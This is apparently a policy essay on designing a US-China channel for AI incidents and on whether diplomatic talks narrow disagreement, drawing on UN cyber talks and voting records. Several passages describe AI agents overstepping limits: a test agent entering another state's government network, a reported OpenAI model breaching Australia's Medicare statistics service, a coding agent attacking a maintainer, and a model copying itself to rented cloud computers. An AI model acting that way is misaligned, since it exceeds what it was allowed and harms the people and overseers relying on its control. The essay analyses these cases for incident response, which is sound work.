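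According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that one side could misread a technical event as an attack if the two sides have no shared criteria for notifying each other. Asia Society argues that an endorsement by the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can define thresholds and authorise a response.

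### What counts as an incident

A few months before the governments agreed on the channel, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh proposed a definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. It would cover only single events in which an AI system fails, acts unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which endanger life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate, would be handled elsewhere, as would attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other. The channel would deal with dangers both governments share, including accidents, loss of control, and theft or misuse by third parties.

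Excluding deliberate attacks by states from the channel seems wise, because accusations would soon crowd out all other messages. But officials may not know at the start of an incident whether a state is responsible, so the rule can only work if they are allowed to send a warning before they find out.

A tired official also has to be able to apply the threshold at night. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a precise threshold for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer could hardly recognise from server logs. European rules for computer failures at financial firms fall in between, using several moderate measures such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

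"National security event" is at the vague end of this range. It leaves each government free to decide what qualifies, but the two could classify the same event differently. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, and cite climate negotiations as an example. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that the industry's safety frameworks also lack a clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

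### Eight criteria and ten test cases

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to write such thresholds. It arranges rules borrowed from public health, finance, aviation and AI law as a series of questions.

| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the event? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | If so, discard |
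| 3. Immediate danger | Has a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have its weights leaked, or has its developer lost control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Do earlier events share the same root cause? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? | Levels 4 and 5 count towards escalation |
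| 6. Spread | Does containment need international coordination? | With severe harm, escalate; otherwise, alert |
| 7. Permanence | Does lasting damage in one country affect others? | Counts towards escalation separately |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a flaw that others share? | If so, alert |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) "Escalate" means the event needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should have the information or may need help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

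The team then applied the questions to ten real or alleged incidents. It classed five as escalations: cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in chatbots' training data. It classed two as alerts: a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The team discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot in India, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and a school shooting, because the AI system was a missed chance to warn the police rather than a cause.

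The third discarded case was the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. Gomez and colleagues' second criterion adopts the military exclusion in existing regulation rather than proposing a new one, so they discarded the case without assessing how much harm it had done.

Gomez and colleagues argue most convincingly against rules that wait for confirmed harm. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model. The developer can see the theft but not what the thief then does on someone else's computers. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have made further copies that nobody can recall. Gomez and colleagues would require a warning before confirmed harm when there is little time to act, when severe and permanent harm is otherwise likely, and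 when no one party can see both the danger and its effects. The third criterion in the table is based on this reasoning.

The test is less convincing as proof that the whole framework works, partly because the team that wrote the criteria also chose and judged the cases. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, depended heavily on judgement. The team counted them as escalations because of their combined severity, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's own descriptions.

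The framework was also not designed for rivals in a crisis. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado describe its purpose as containment, mitigation and shared response, which assumes that the countries want to help one another. Three of the five escalations were campaigns linked to the Chinese or Russian state. Reporting the first of these on a US-China channel would have meant Washington notifying Beijing of what it regarded as Beijing's own spying. The other two escalations built up from many small harms, with no single event to report. Elmgren and Koh's definition would exclude all five.

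Neither proposal addresses whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack, which is the most important question between rivals. Even an accident that does little damage may look like the start of a much larger operation.

### From a company to the other government

Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have nearly all the early evidence of most AI incidents and the least incentive to report them. But intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors exposed the Russian campaigns, which better monitoring by developers would not have caught. Open models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run and modify one without the developer seeing it.

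A government therefore needs a way to get information from its own companies before it can warn anyone else. Existing rules give companies very different deadlines for providing it.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; up to 15 days for other cases |

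*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes most of these rules and notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A report under either American law goes to a state government, and someone must then pass it to Washington. Even the European deadlines are slow for a crisis. If a company took one day to notice a breach and the full five days to report it, and its government took another day to write a message, the rival would hear about the breach a week after it happened.

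China has started to build its own system. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and TC260 has issued guidance that sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Zhang and colleagues caution that Chinese measures still deal mainly with content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The two governments could nonetheless compare their categories without revealing anything about a model.

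*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have companies decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, an approach borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous fields. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes these formal reports from informal, continuous information sharing. A crisis channel needs both, because an engineer may be willing to tell a trusted official about an odd event long before the company's lawyers agree that it meets a legal definition.

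Each government must then decide who is responsible for responding to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government should know beforehand who would detect the escape, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American end, with technical advice from CAISI, because the department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. These pairs make more sense than the trade officials who negotiated the channel, though CAISI would need a firmer position than it has had in 2026.

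Elmgren and Koh admit that company reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start the channel anyway because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. That is reasonable as long as each side remembers that the other government may know less than its companies do. The US government might say nothing about an incident, for example, only because nobody had told it.

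### How certain to be, and what to say

Officials will rarely know the cause of an incident in the first hours. Gomez and colleagues include a level of confidence with their question about whether AI was involved, so a government could report a suspicion without presenting it as fact. They deliberately leave out intent, which officials can seldom establish so early. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations similarly require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate.

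Intent is harder to leave out of messages between rivals, because it is what the receiver most wants to know. The sender can at least separate what it knows from what it believes. For example, a government can often check quickly that its armed forces did not order an action, but it may need months to establish that nobody in the country intended it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The format is useful for comparing incidents afterwards but far too detailed for a first warning. Reports under the EU code also cover a great deal, including the chain of events, the harm, the corrective actions and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But companies can add information in stages, with updates every four weeks and a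 final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A crisis channel could also collect information in stages, with much shorter deadlines.

| Field | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, when, and which system it affected | A full timeline |
| Origin | The organisation running the AI system, if known | Evidence for this |
| Government role | Whether any state agency ordered or knew of it | The results of internal checks |
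| Status | Still active, stopped or unknown | Proof that it has stopped |
| Confidence | Which statements are confirmed | Corrections |
| Request | What the receiver should check or preserve | Proposed joint steps |
| Contact | A named office and the time of the next message | Further contacts |

The list above is one possible minimum, which the two governments would have to negotiate. Elmgren and Koh want both sides to agree on a standard template beforehand and limit messages to technical facts, with no arguments about blame and no exchange of intelligence.

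The receiver's obligations are just as important. If Washington tells Beijing that an agent has entered a Chinese network, Chinese officials will examine that network. They might also publish the message, use it to justify sanctions or study it for clues about American models. Elmgren and Koh describe a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments, so nothing would prevent this. The governments could still promise to acknowledge a warning within an hour, keep it confidential for a few days and use it first to contain the damage. It would at least be easy to notice if the promise of confidentiality were broken.

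### Military systems

Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge of the channel, because military contacts are among the first that governments suspend when relations deteriorate. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world. The US-China defence telephone link can require 48 hours' notice for a call, which is a practical problem for both proposals.

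*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* describes an incident that could not wait that long. An American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell Chinese forces that the system's behaviour is unintended. A civilian channel that excluded this case would not cover one of the accidents most likely to start a fight.

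After Shenzhen, Bessent reported an agreement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. A weapon that fired without an order would violate that understanding, and its owner would have good reason to explain quickly. But Bessent did not say whether the incident channel would carry such an explanation.

One solution is to let the civilian office receive any first warning and pass it to the right ministry, while technical discussions about weapons could stay in the defence channels. This would also help when neither government yet knows whether an AI system is civilian or military. However, the armed forces on both sides would have to trust civilians with urgent and embarrassing news.

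### A test that crosses a border

Suppose a company in State A is testing an AI agent on a Monday. The agent goes beyond its task and enters a non-public part of a government statistics service in State B. The company notices on Tuesday and stops the test, but its engineers don't yet know whether the agent copied any data.

The company's lawyers ask whether it has to tell anyone. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so a reporting law that requires confirmed harm does not apply. If the company calls its government on Wednesday anyway, an official has to decide whether to warn State B. The answer is probably no under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because there is no large-scale danger to life or property. It may well be yes under Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, because the developer lost control of the agent, if only for a day. The decision depends on which definition applies, and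 the United States and China have not publicly chosen one.

If State A does send a warning, it can say that a private company ran the test, that no government agency ordered it and that the agent has stopped. It can also give the times of the intrusion and the addresses of the company's computers, which State B can compare with its own records. If the records match, the explanation is still unproven, but State B has a reason to keep listening. If State B's records show that the activity continued on Thursday, it knows the message was wrong or incomplete.

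Something similar happened to Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of the country's public health insurance system, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

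Australia lost at least two months even though it is a US ally. Its officials could have used that time to preserve records, look for other intruders and repair the service before someone hostile found the same weakness. They could also have told the public themselves. By September they probably had to rely more on the company's account, because systems tend to delete the old logs that hold this kind of evidence. The delay did not risk a conflict, because nobody in Canberra had reason to think Washington was attacking Medicare.

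A Chinese ministry would have had less reason to be calm. Suppose its technicians had found the same intrusion in July, before anyone told them. They would have seen an American company's model inside a government system and heard nothing from Washington. They might have inferred espionage, a rehearsal for a larger attack or a test of how quickly China would notice. The American government might not have known about the breach either, but officials in Beijing would have struggled to believe this, because CAISI evaluates OpenAI's models. An explanation in September would then have sounded like a cover story, and it would have come in the month that China's minister of state security named an OpenAI model as a danger to critical infrastructure.

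The planned channel would probably not have carried a warning in the Australian case. An American official who considered the direct effects minor could easily have decided that the incident was not a national security event. The two governments could fix this by adding unauthorised entry into a foreign government's network to the events that always require notice, whatever the damage.

### Weaknesses, cover stories and false alarms

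Whether a government sends a warning may depend on whose weakness it would reveal. In the Medicare case, the sender would have had to make the embarrassing admission that a company's controls had failed, but the vulnerable system belonged to the receiver. Silence would have been worse for a rival in the receiver's position, because an American company would have known about a hole in its government's network. Stolen weights are a much harder case. If Washington told Beijing that a powerful American model was circulating among criminals, Chinese agencies might try to get a copy. A government could limit its message to the dangers the model posed and the signs of its use, but it would probably hesitate to send even that.

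An attacker could also call its attack an accident, so a warning's credibility depends on when it arrives. Suppose State B believes that 20 out of every 100 intrusions from State A are accidents and 80 are attacks. State A gives early warning of 80% of its accidents and sends a false accident warning with 10% of its attacks. For every 100 intrusions, State B then receives 16 honest warnings and 8 false ones, so a warning raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 20% to 67%. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 5%, because only 4 of the remaining 76 intrusions are accidents.

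False warnings could plausibly be this rare if State B had not yet discovered the intrusion, because a spy who reveals a secret operation loses it. The spy has nothing to lose by claiming an accident after the intrusion is discovered, or after an attack that everyone can see, such as a blackout. If 40% of attacks came with a false warning, a warning would raise the chance of an accident only to 33%. A warning is therefore fairly good evidence of honesty only if it comes before State B has discovered the intrusion.

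The receiver may also stop paying attention if there are too many alerts. Gomez and colleagues faced a similar problem with psychological harm, which is always happening somewhere, so a rule that treated it as an emergency would be triggered permanently and soon become meaningless. They propose setting a normal level and reporting only unusual changes from it. For a crisis channel, separating routine exchanges from urgent warnings would be simpler, perhaps with different labels and different people on call. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency contact to keep the channel in working order, but a duty officer should not have to search through a hundred routine notes a month to find an urgent warning.

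Fear of blame discourages warnings. The Future Society (2026) lists encouraging disclosure among the unsolved problems of managing AI incidents. Under the EU code, a company that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so, and international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. Rival governments could adopt the same principle in one sentence. This would not stop an angry government from demanding an apology, as Beijing did after the 2001 collision near Hainan, but the official who sends a warning could cite the principle to show that the warning does not admit wrongdoing.

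Joint exercises, which Xiao has also recommended, could test all of this. Gomez and Machado found that walking through real incidents exposed thresholds that nobody could apply under time pressure. American and Chinese officials could do the same with the Medicare case. Each team would decide separately whether to send a warning, and they would then compare answers so that they could discover disagreements before an emergency.

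The strongest precedents are lists of events that governments must always report. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza, without waiting for deaths or judging whether the outbreak will spread. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, imposes a similar duty for radioactive releases that could affect other countries.

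A list like this reduces the discretion that makes governments hesitate. An official who reports a listed event is following a rule and need not persuade a minister that the warning is worth the embarrassment. If the official stays silent and the event becomes known, the other government can cite the rule. For AI, the list could start with the three dangers in Gomez and colleagues' third criterion and add entry into another government's systems.

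But no test can confirm loss of control over an AI system the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. RAND recommends that governments and developers first agree on a definition and criteria for detection. The health rules also show that a duty to notify can achieve little on its own. They had existed for years before COVID-19, yet Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) calls the world's response to the pandemic disjointed. It finds that governments handle crises best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. The US-China channel does not yet have a publicly named office on either side.

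## Whether talks reduce disagreement between rivals

Rivals often sign texts whose main terms they understand differently, so a signature is poor evidence that they now disagree less. The AI talks are too recent to show whether discussion narrows such differences. The UN talks on cyber security have a longer record, as the same governments have been arguing there about a similar technology for over twenty years.

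### Disputes over rules and over cases

Researchers use the term "contestation" for open dispute over a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes over a norm's validity from disputes over its application. A government that argues torture is sometimes right contests the validity of the ban on torture, while one that accepts the ban but argues that sleep deprivation is not torture contests only its application. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect a norm to survive disputes over its application, but to weaken when governments keep rejecting the norm itself.

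*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares four present-day norms, including the torture ban and the moratorium on commercial whaling, with the older practices of privateering and the slave trade. The results mostly fit the theory. In the present-day cases, challengers went from disputing how a norm was applied to rejecting the norm itself when they came to see the international institution as unfair. In the older cases, the challengers' power mattered more. The sample of six cases is small, but it suggests that a government that feels outmanoeuvred in a forum may reject the rule as well as the forum.

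The political scientist Antje Wiener sees more value in dispute. In *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), she argues that a norm becomes legitimate when the people it governs have had a real chance to challenge it, so arguing over a norm can strengthen it.

For AI weapons, the rule might be that a person must approve every target. A government could contest the rule itself, arguing that software makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, or contest only its application, arguing that an officer who approved fifty targets in ten minutes complied with it. The rule would mean very little if every army treated such approvals as enough, so even the seemingly milder dispute over application could undermine it. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly found that norms stay robust only if disputes over application do not become permanent.

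If talks reduce disagreement, rival governments might accept wording closer to each other's, vote against each other less often, or change what their forces and agencies do. Wording is the easiest to observe, but governments can agree on a vague phrase and still disagree about the issue. A country's vote may change only because the text, its sponsor or the country's government has changed. What forces and agencies do matters most, but states keep much of it secret.

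### Cyber talks at the United Nations

Russia brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly later set up a series of expert groups, which always included the United States, Russia and China, and then larger groups open to every member state.

| Year | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 15 governments | No agreed report |
| 2010 | 15 governments | Call for further dialogue on norms and confidence-building |
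| 2013 | 15 governments | Agreement that international law applies to cyberspace |
| 2015 | 20 governments | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2017 | 25 governments | No agreed report |
| 2021 | An open-ended group and, separately, 25 governments | Agreed reports from both |
| 2025 | A second open-ended group | Agreed report and a permanent mechanism |

Under the 2015 UN norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack emergency response teams or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should also help victims of attacks, protect supply chains and report vulnerabilities. The General Assembly endorsed the norms without a vote. But the infrastructure norm covers only acts that violate a state's "obligations under international law", so governments that disagreed about the law could all accept it.

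In June 2017 the next group broke down over this question. The United States and its allies wanted the report to mention self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law. Cuba's representative objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, said some participants seemed to think their governments could act online without limits. An earlier group had agreed in 2013 that international law applied, so formally the dispute was about how it applied. But a government that accepts international law in general and will not name the law of war comes close to contesting that law's validity.

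The following year Russia and the United States sponsored rival processes. The Assembly approved both, with 119 votes to 46 for Russia's open-ended group and 138 to 12 for a new American-backed expert group. Many governments voted for both. Each group still agreed on a report in 2021. The expert group's report mentioned humanitarian law and added that recalling its principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict, which addressed Cuba's objection almost directly. Cuba was not a member this time, so nobody knows whether the sentence would have satisfied it. But Russia and China, which were members, accepted wording on which the 2017 group had failed to agree.

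The talks also survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The second open-ended group, under a Singaporean chair, produced agreed reports every year from 2022 to 2025. It created a directory in which each participating government names diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. The directory opened in May 2024, and more than a hundred governments have joined. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts respond. There is little public evidence, though, that governments have used the directory in a serious incident.

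In July 2025 the group agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. It also decides by consensus. Russia still wants a binding treaty, while most Western governments would rather apply the existing norms, so the agreement mainly gives them a single forum in which to keep debating the question.

State hacking continued throughout. In December 2015, a few months after the experts agreed on the eleven norms, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In June 2017, the month the talks broke down, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt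 Typhoon had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies this and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese universities and infrastructure.

Supporters of the norms can reply that there might have been more attacks without them, though nobody can test this. They can also note that governments deny such attacks rather than defend them. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, a norm that nobody openly rejects is fairly strong. That standard seems too generous for cyber operations, because a government that can plausibly deny an attack has no need to contest the norm. The UN talks have clearly brought states' wording closer together, but there is no good evidence that they have changed what intelligence services do.

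### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The United States had long insisted on this distinction, which China had never before accepted so plainly. G20 leaders adopted similar language that November.

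The US security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016, based on 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. The number of networks compromised each month had fallen from over 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. If the pledge had caused this fall, it would be the strongest known case of a conversation between presidents changing how one of their states behaved online.

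But FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. The US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption within them. In August 2015 American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions. Reuters reported that the steepest fall came that summer, before the presidents reached any agreement. Some hackers may also have become harder for FireEye to detect, and 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge.

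The pledge is hard to separate from the pressure on Beijing, because the threat of sanctions gave it a reason to negotiate and the pledge gave it a dignified way to respond. Talks may have helped turn that pressure into a clear commitment, but they would probably have achieved much less without it.

The improvement did not last. By 2018 American officials said China had resumed commercial theft. That December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing from technology companies by hacking the firms that managed their computers. US officials called this a breach of the pledge. Beijing denied the accusation but did not argue that commercial theft was acceptable. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China's conduct had worsened along with the rest of the relationship, even though the pledge had not changed.

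### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

UN members vote on a disarmament resolution twice, first in the General Assembly's First Committee and some weeks later in the full Assembly. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution and stage | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee | 164-5-8 | 161-3-13 | 156-5-8 |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly | 152-4-11 | 166-3-15 | 164-6-7 |
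| Military AI, full Assembly | – | 159-2-5 | 167-5-5 |

Votes in favour fell from 164 to 161 to 156 in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but rose by twelve in the full Assembly over the same period. Most of the difference comes from attendance, since 26 members did not vote when the Assembly met three days before Christmas in 2023. Among the governments that took part, support stayed between 90 and 93 per cent in all six votes. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to give the committee result for 2026, which would fit the same pattern.

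The totals conceal some movement by the governments that matter most.

| | Autonomous weapons: 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Military AI: 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against | For | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | For | For or absent |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Against | Abstained | For or absent | For | For or absent |
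| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | For | Against |

India came closest to being persuaded. It opposed the first text in the 2023 roll call and abstained in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only opponents and abstainers for 2025, and India was neither. North Korea moved the other way, from abstaining in 2023 to opposing. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine supported the text in 2023, abstained in 2024, and were not among the opponents or abstainers in 2025. Romania borders Ukraine, and the other four border Russia or Belarus, so the war in Ukraine may explain their doubts better than the diplomacy in New York does.

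The United States changed its position the most. In 2024 it voted for the first UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, as did China, India and Israel (UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, 2024). A year later it voted against the successor resolution, which asked for little more than a three-day exchange of views. It explained that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first UN meeting of its kind, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

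The change of president in January 2025 explains this reversal better than anything in the talks. The autonomous weapons text had also changed, because Austria and its 30 co-sponsors had dropped the previous year's requirement for consultations but added a reference to future negotiations, which Washington may have disliked. In a 2017 study of UN voting, the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten used resolutions that return with nearly the same wording to distinguish changes in a government's views from changes in what it is voting on. Two or three years of votes on AI texts whose wording keeps changing are not enough for that method.

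Governments have also divided over civilian AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV* (2025). In November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft supporting both bodies by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected. A Russian diplomat presents the vote as a win over Western opposition in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

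A vote on a rival's draft partly reflects how governments feel about the rival, so the fall from unanimity to 79 votes may not mean that agreement collapsed. European governments had helped to create the two institutions and had taken part in them. They were more likely objecting to a text written by Russia, or to particular phrases in it, than to the institutions.

### How positions have moved

In the 2023 debate on autonomous weapons, Iran and Türkiye complained that there was no agreed definition, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States objected to a second forum that might compete with the expert group in Geneva. Neither complaint challenged having rules for these weapons. One delegation, apparently Russia's, went further and argued that autonomous weapons could be less prone to error than human operators, according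 to the verbatim record from the United Nations (2023).

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a description of these weapons, which partly met the complaint about definitions. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the description a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Governments may still read parts of it differently, but they now have specific wording to argue about. Russia still opposed any new restrictions, so discussion seems to have helped with the definition but not with Russia's basic objection.

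*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how American statements on AI governance have hardened. Trump's first administration endorsed AI principles at the OECD and the G20 in 2019, and the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS finds China's position much steadier, with consistent support for rules made through the UN.

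CSIS chose and interpreted the statements itself, without a stated coding method. The American change is still obvious from the words and the votes, but the claim about China is harder to check, because a government can declare support for the UN for years while changing its mind about what the UN should do. Washington's votes against UN texts also make it look further from Beijing on human control than it is, because Trump reportedly endorsed human control in Shenzhen and the United States objects mainly to the UN itself.

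In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) and his team counted words in 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in discussions of AI governance. He concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept AI apart from other rivalries, and that this record will limit what governments can do later.

The count may well be right, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. G20 governments write their communiqués by consensus, and no member would let the others describe it as a rival, so the communiqués would leave out rivalry whether relations were good or terrible. Turobov's article does not explain how his team chose and coded the passages, or compare them with what the same governments said at home. The documents also predate Trump's return to office. A better test would compare national speeches on AI from before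 and after a round of talks, using coders who did not know which were which.

In 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with only five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More governments now have positions on AI that need to be reconciled.

### Experiments and statistics

Laboratory experiments provide strong evidence that talking increases cooperation. In a 2010 review, the psychologist David Balliet combined 45 estimates from experiments in which players could gain by betraying one another. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, so a typical player who could talk was more cooperative than roughly five out of six who could not. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21 standard deviations) than for written messages (0.46).

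Most of the players were strangers with small sums at stake and no history of conflict. They also decided for themselves, whereas diplomats act for governments. In a 2003 review, Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups compete with each other more than individuals do. Talks between rival delegations therefore probably have a much smaller effect.

Research on prejudice tests more directly whether contact changes beliefs. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 randomised studies in 2019, all of which measured attitudes at least a day after the contact began. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, and few studies looked at adults over 25, so the result is weak evidence about middle-aged officers who have spent their careers preparing to fight the other side.

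The closest evidence on rival governments comes from archives. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2019) used statistical methods to analyse over 18,000 declassified American documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. Private Soviet statements changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, but Soviet actions mattered more than either. So officials do listen to what a rival says in private, but in this case they learned how determined Moscow was, which does not mean they came to agree with it.

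Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush (2021) found that a foreign leader's visit raised public approval of the visitor's government by a few percentage points. They studied 86 visits that took place during opinion surveys, comparing 32,456 people interviewed just before or just after the leader arrived. The comparison is fairly convincing because the interview dates were unrelated to the visits, but the study did not measure whether the two governments disagreed any less.

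Most published crisis simulations involving AI do not test whether talks reduce disagreement between rivals. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, send messages, trade and attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national-security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed over particular actions. The models in both studies are long out of date. Neither team tested whether earlier talks between the two sides changed the outcome. Organisers could do so without much difficulty by giving half of the teams an hour to talk with their opponents before the crisis began, then comparing how often each half mistook an accident for an attack.

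### Who chooses to talk

Governments tend to meet when relations are already improving, so the improvement may explain both the meeting and the calm that follows it.

Imagine 100 pairs of rival states. Relations are improving in 60 pairs, and 80% of these hold talks. Relations are worsening in the other 40, and only 20% of these hold talks. Suppose talks have no effect, and a crisis follows in 10% of the improving pairs and 40% of the worsening ones. Of the 56 pairs that talk, about 8 will have a crisis, or 14%. Of the 44 that don't, about 14 will, or 32%. Talks would appear to cut the risk of a crisis by more than half, even though they had no effect.

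The US-China record probably has this bias. Beijing cancelled military contacts in 2022, when relations were bad, and restored them in 2023, when both presidents wanted better relations. The AI dialogue of 2026 coincided with a trade truce. If the next year is quiet, the cause may be the truce rather than the dialogue.

The bias can also make talks look less effective than they are, since governments sometimes talk because they fear a war, and mediators often go to the most dangerous disputes. Kyle Beardsley (2008) found that mediation makes a crisis less likely to return soon but more likely to return later. A mediator may press the two sides into a settlement that stops working when the pressure ends, or the mediated disputes may have been harder from the start.

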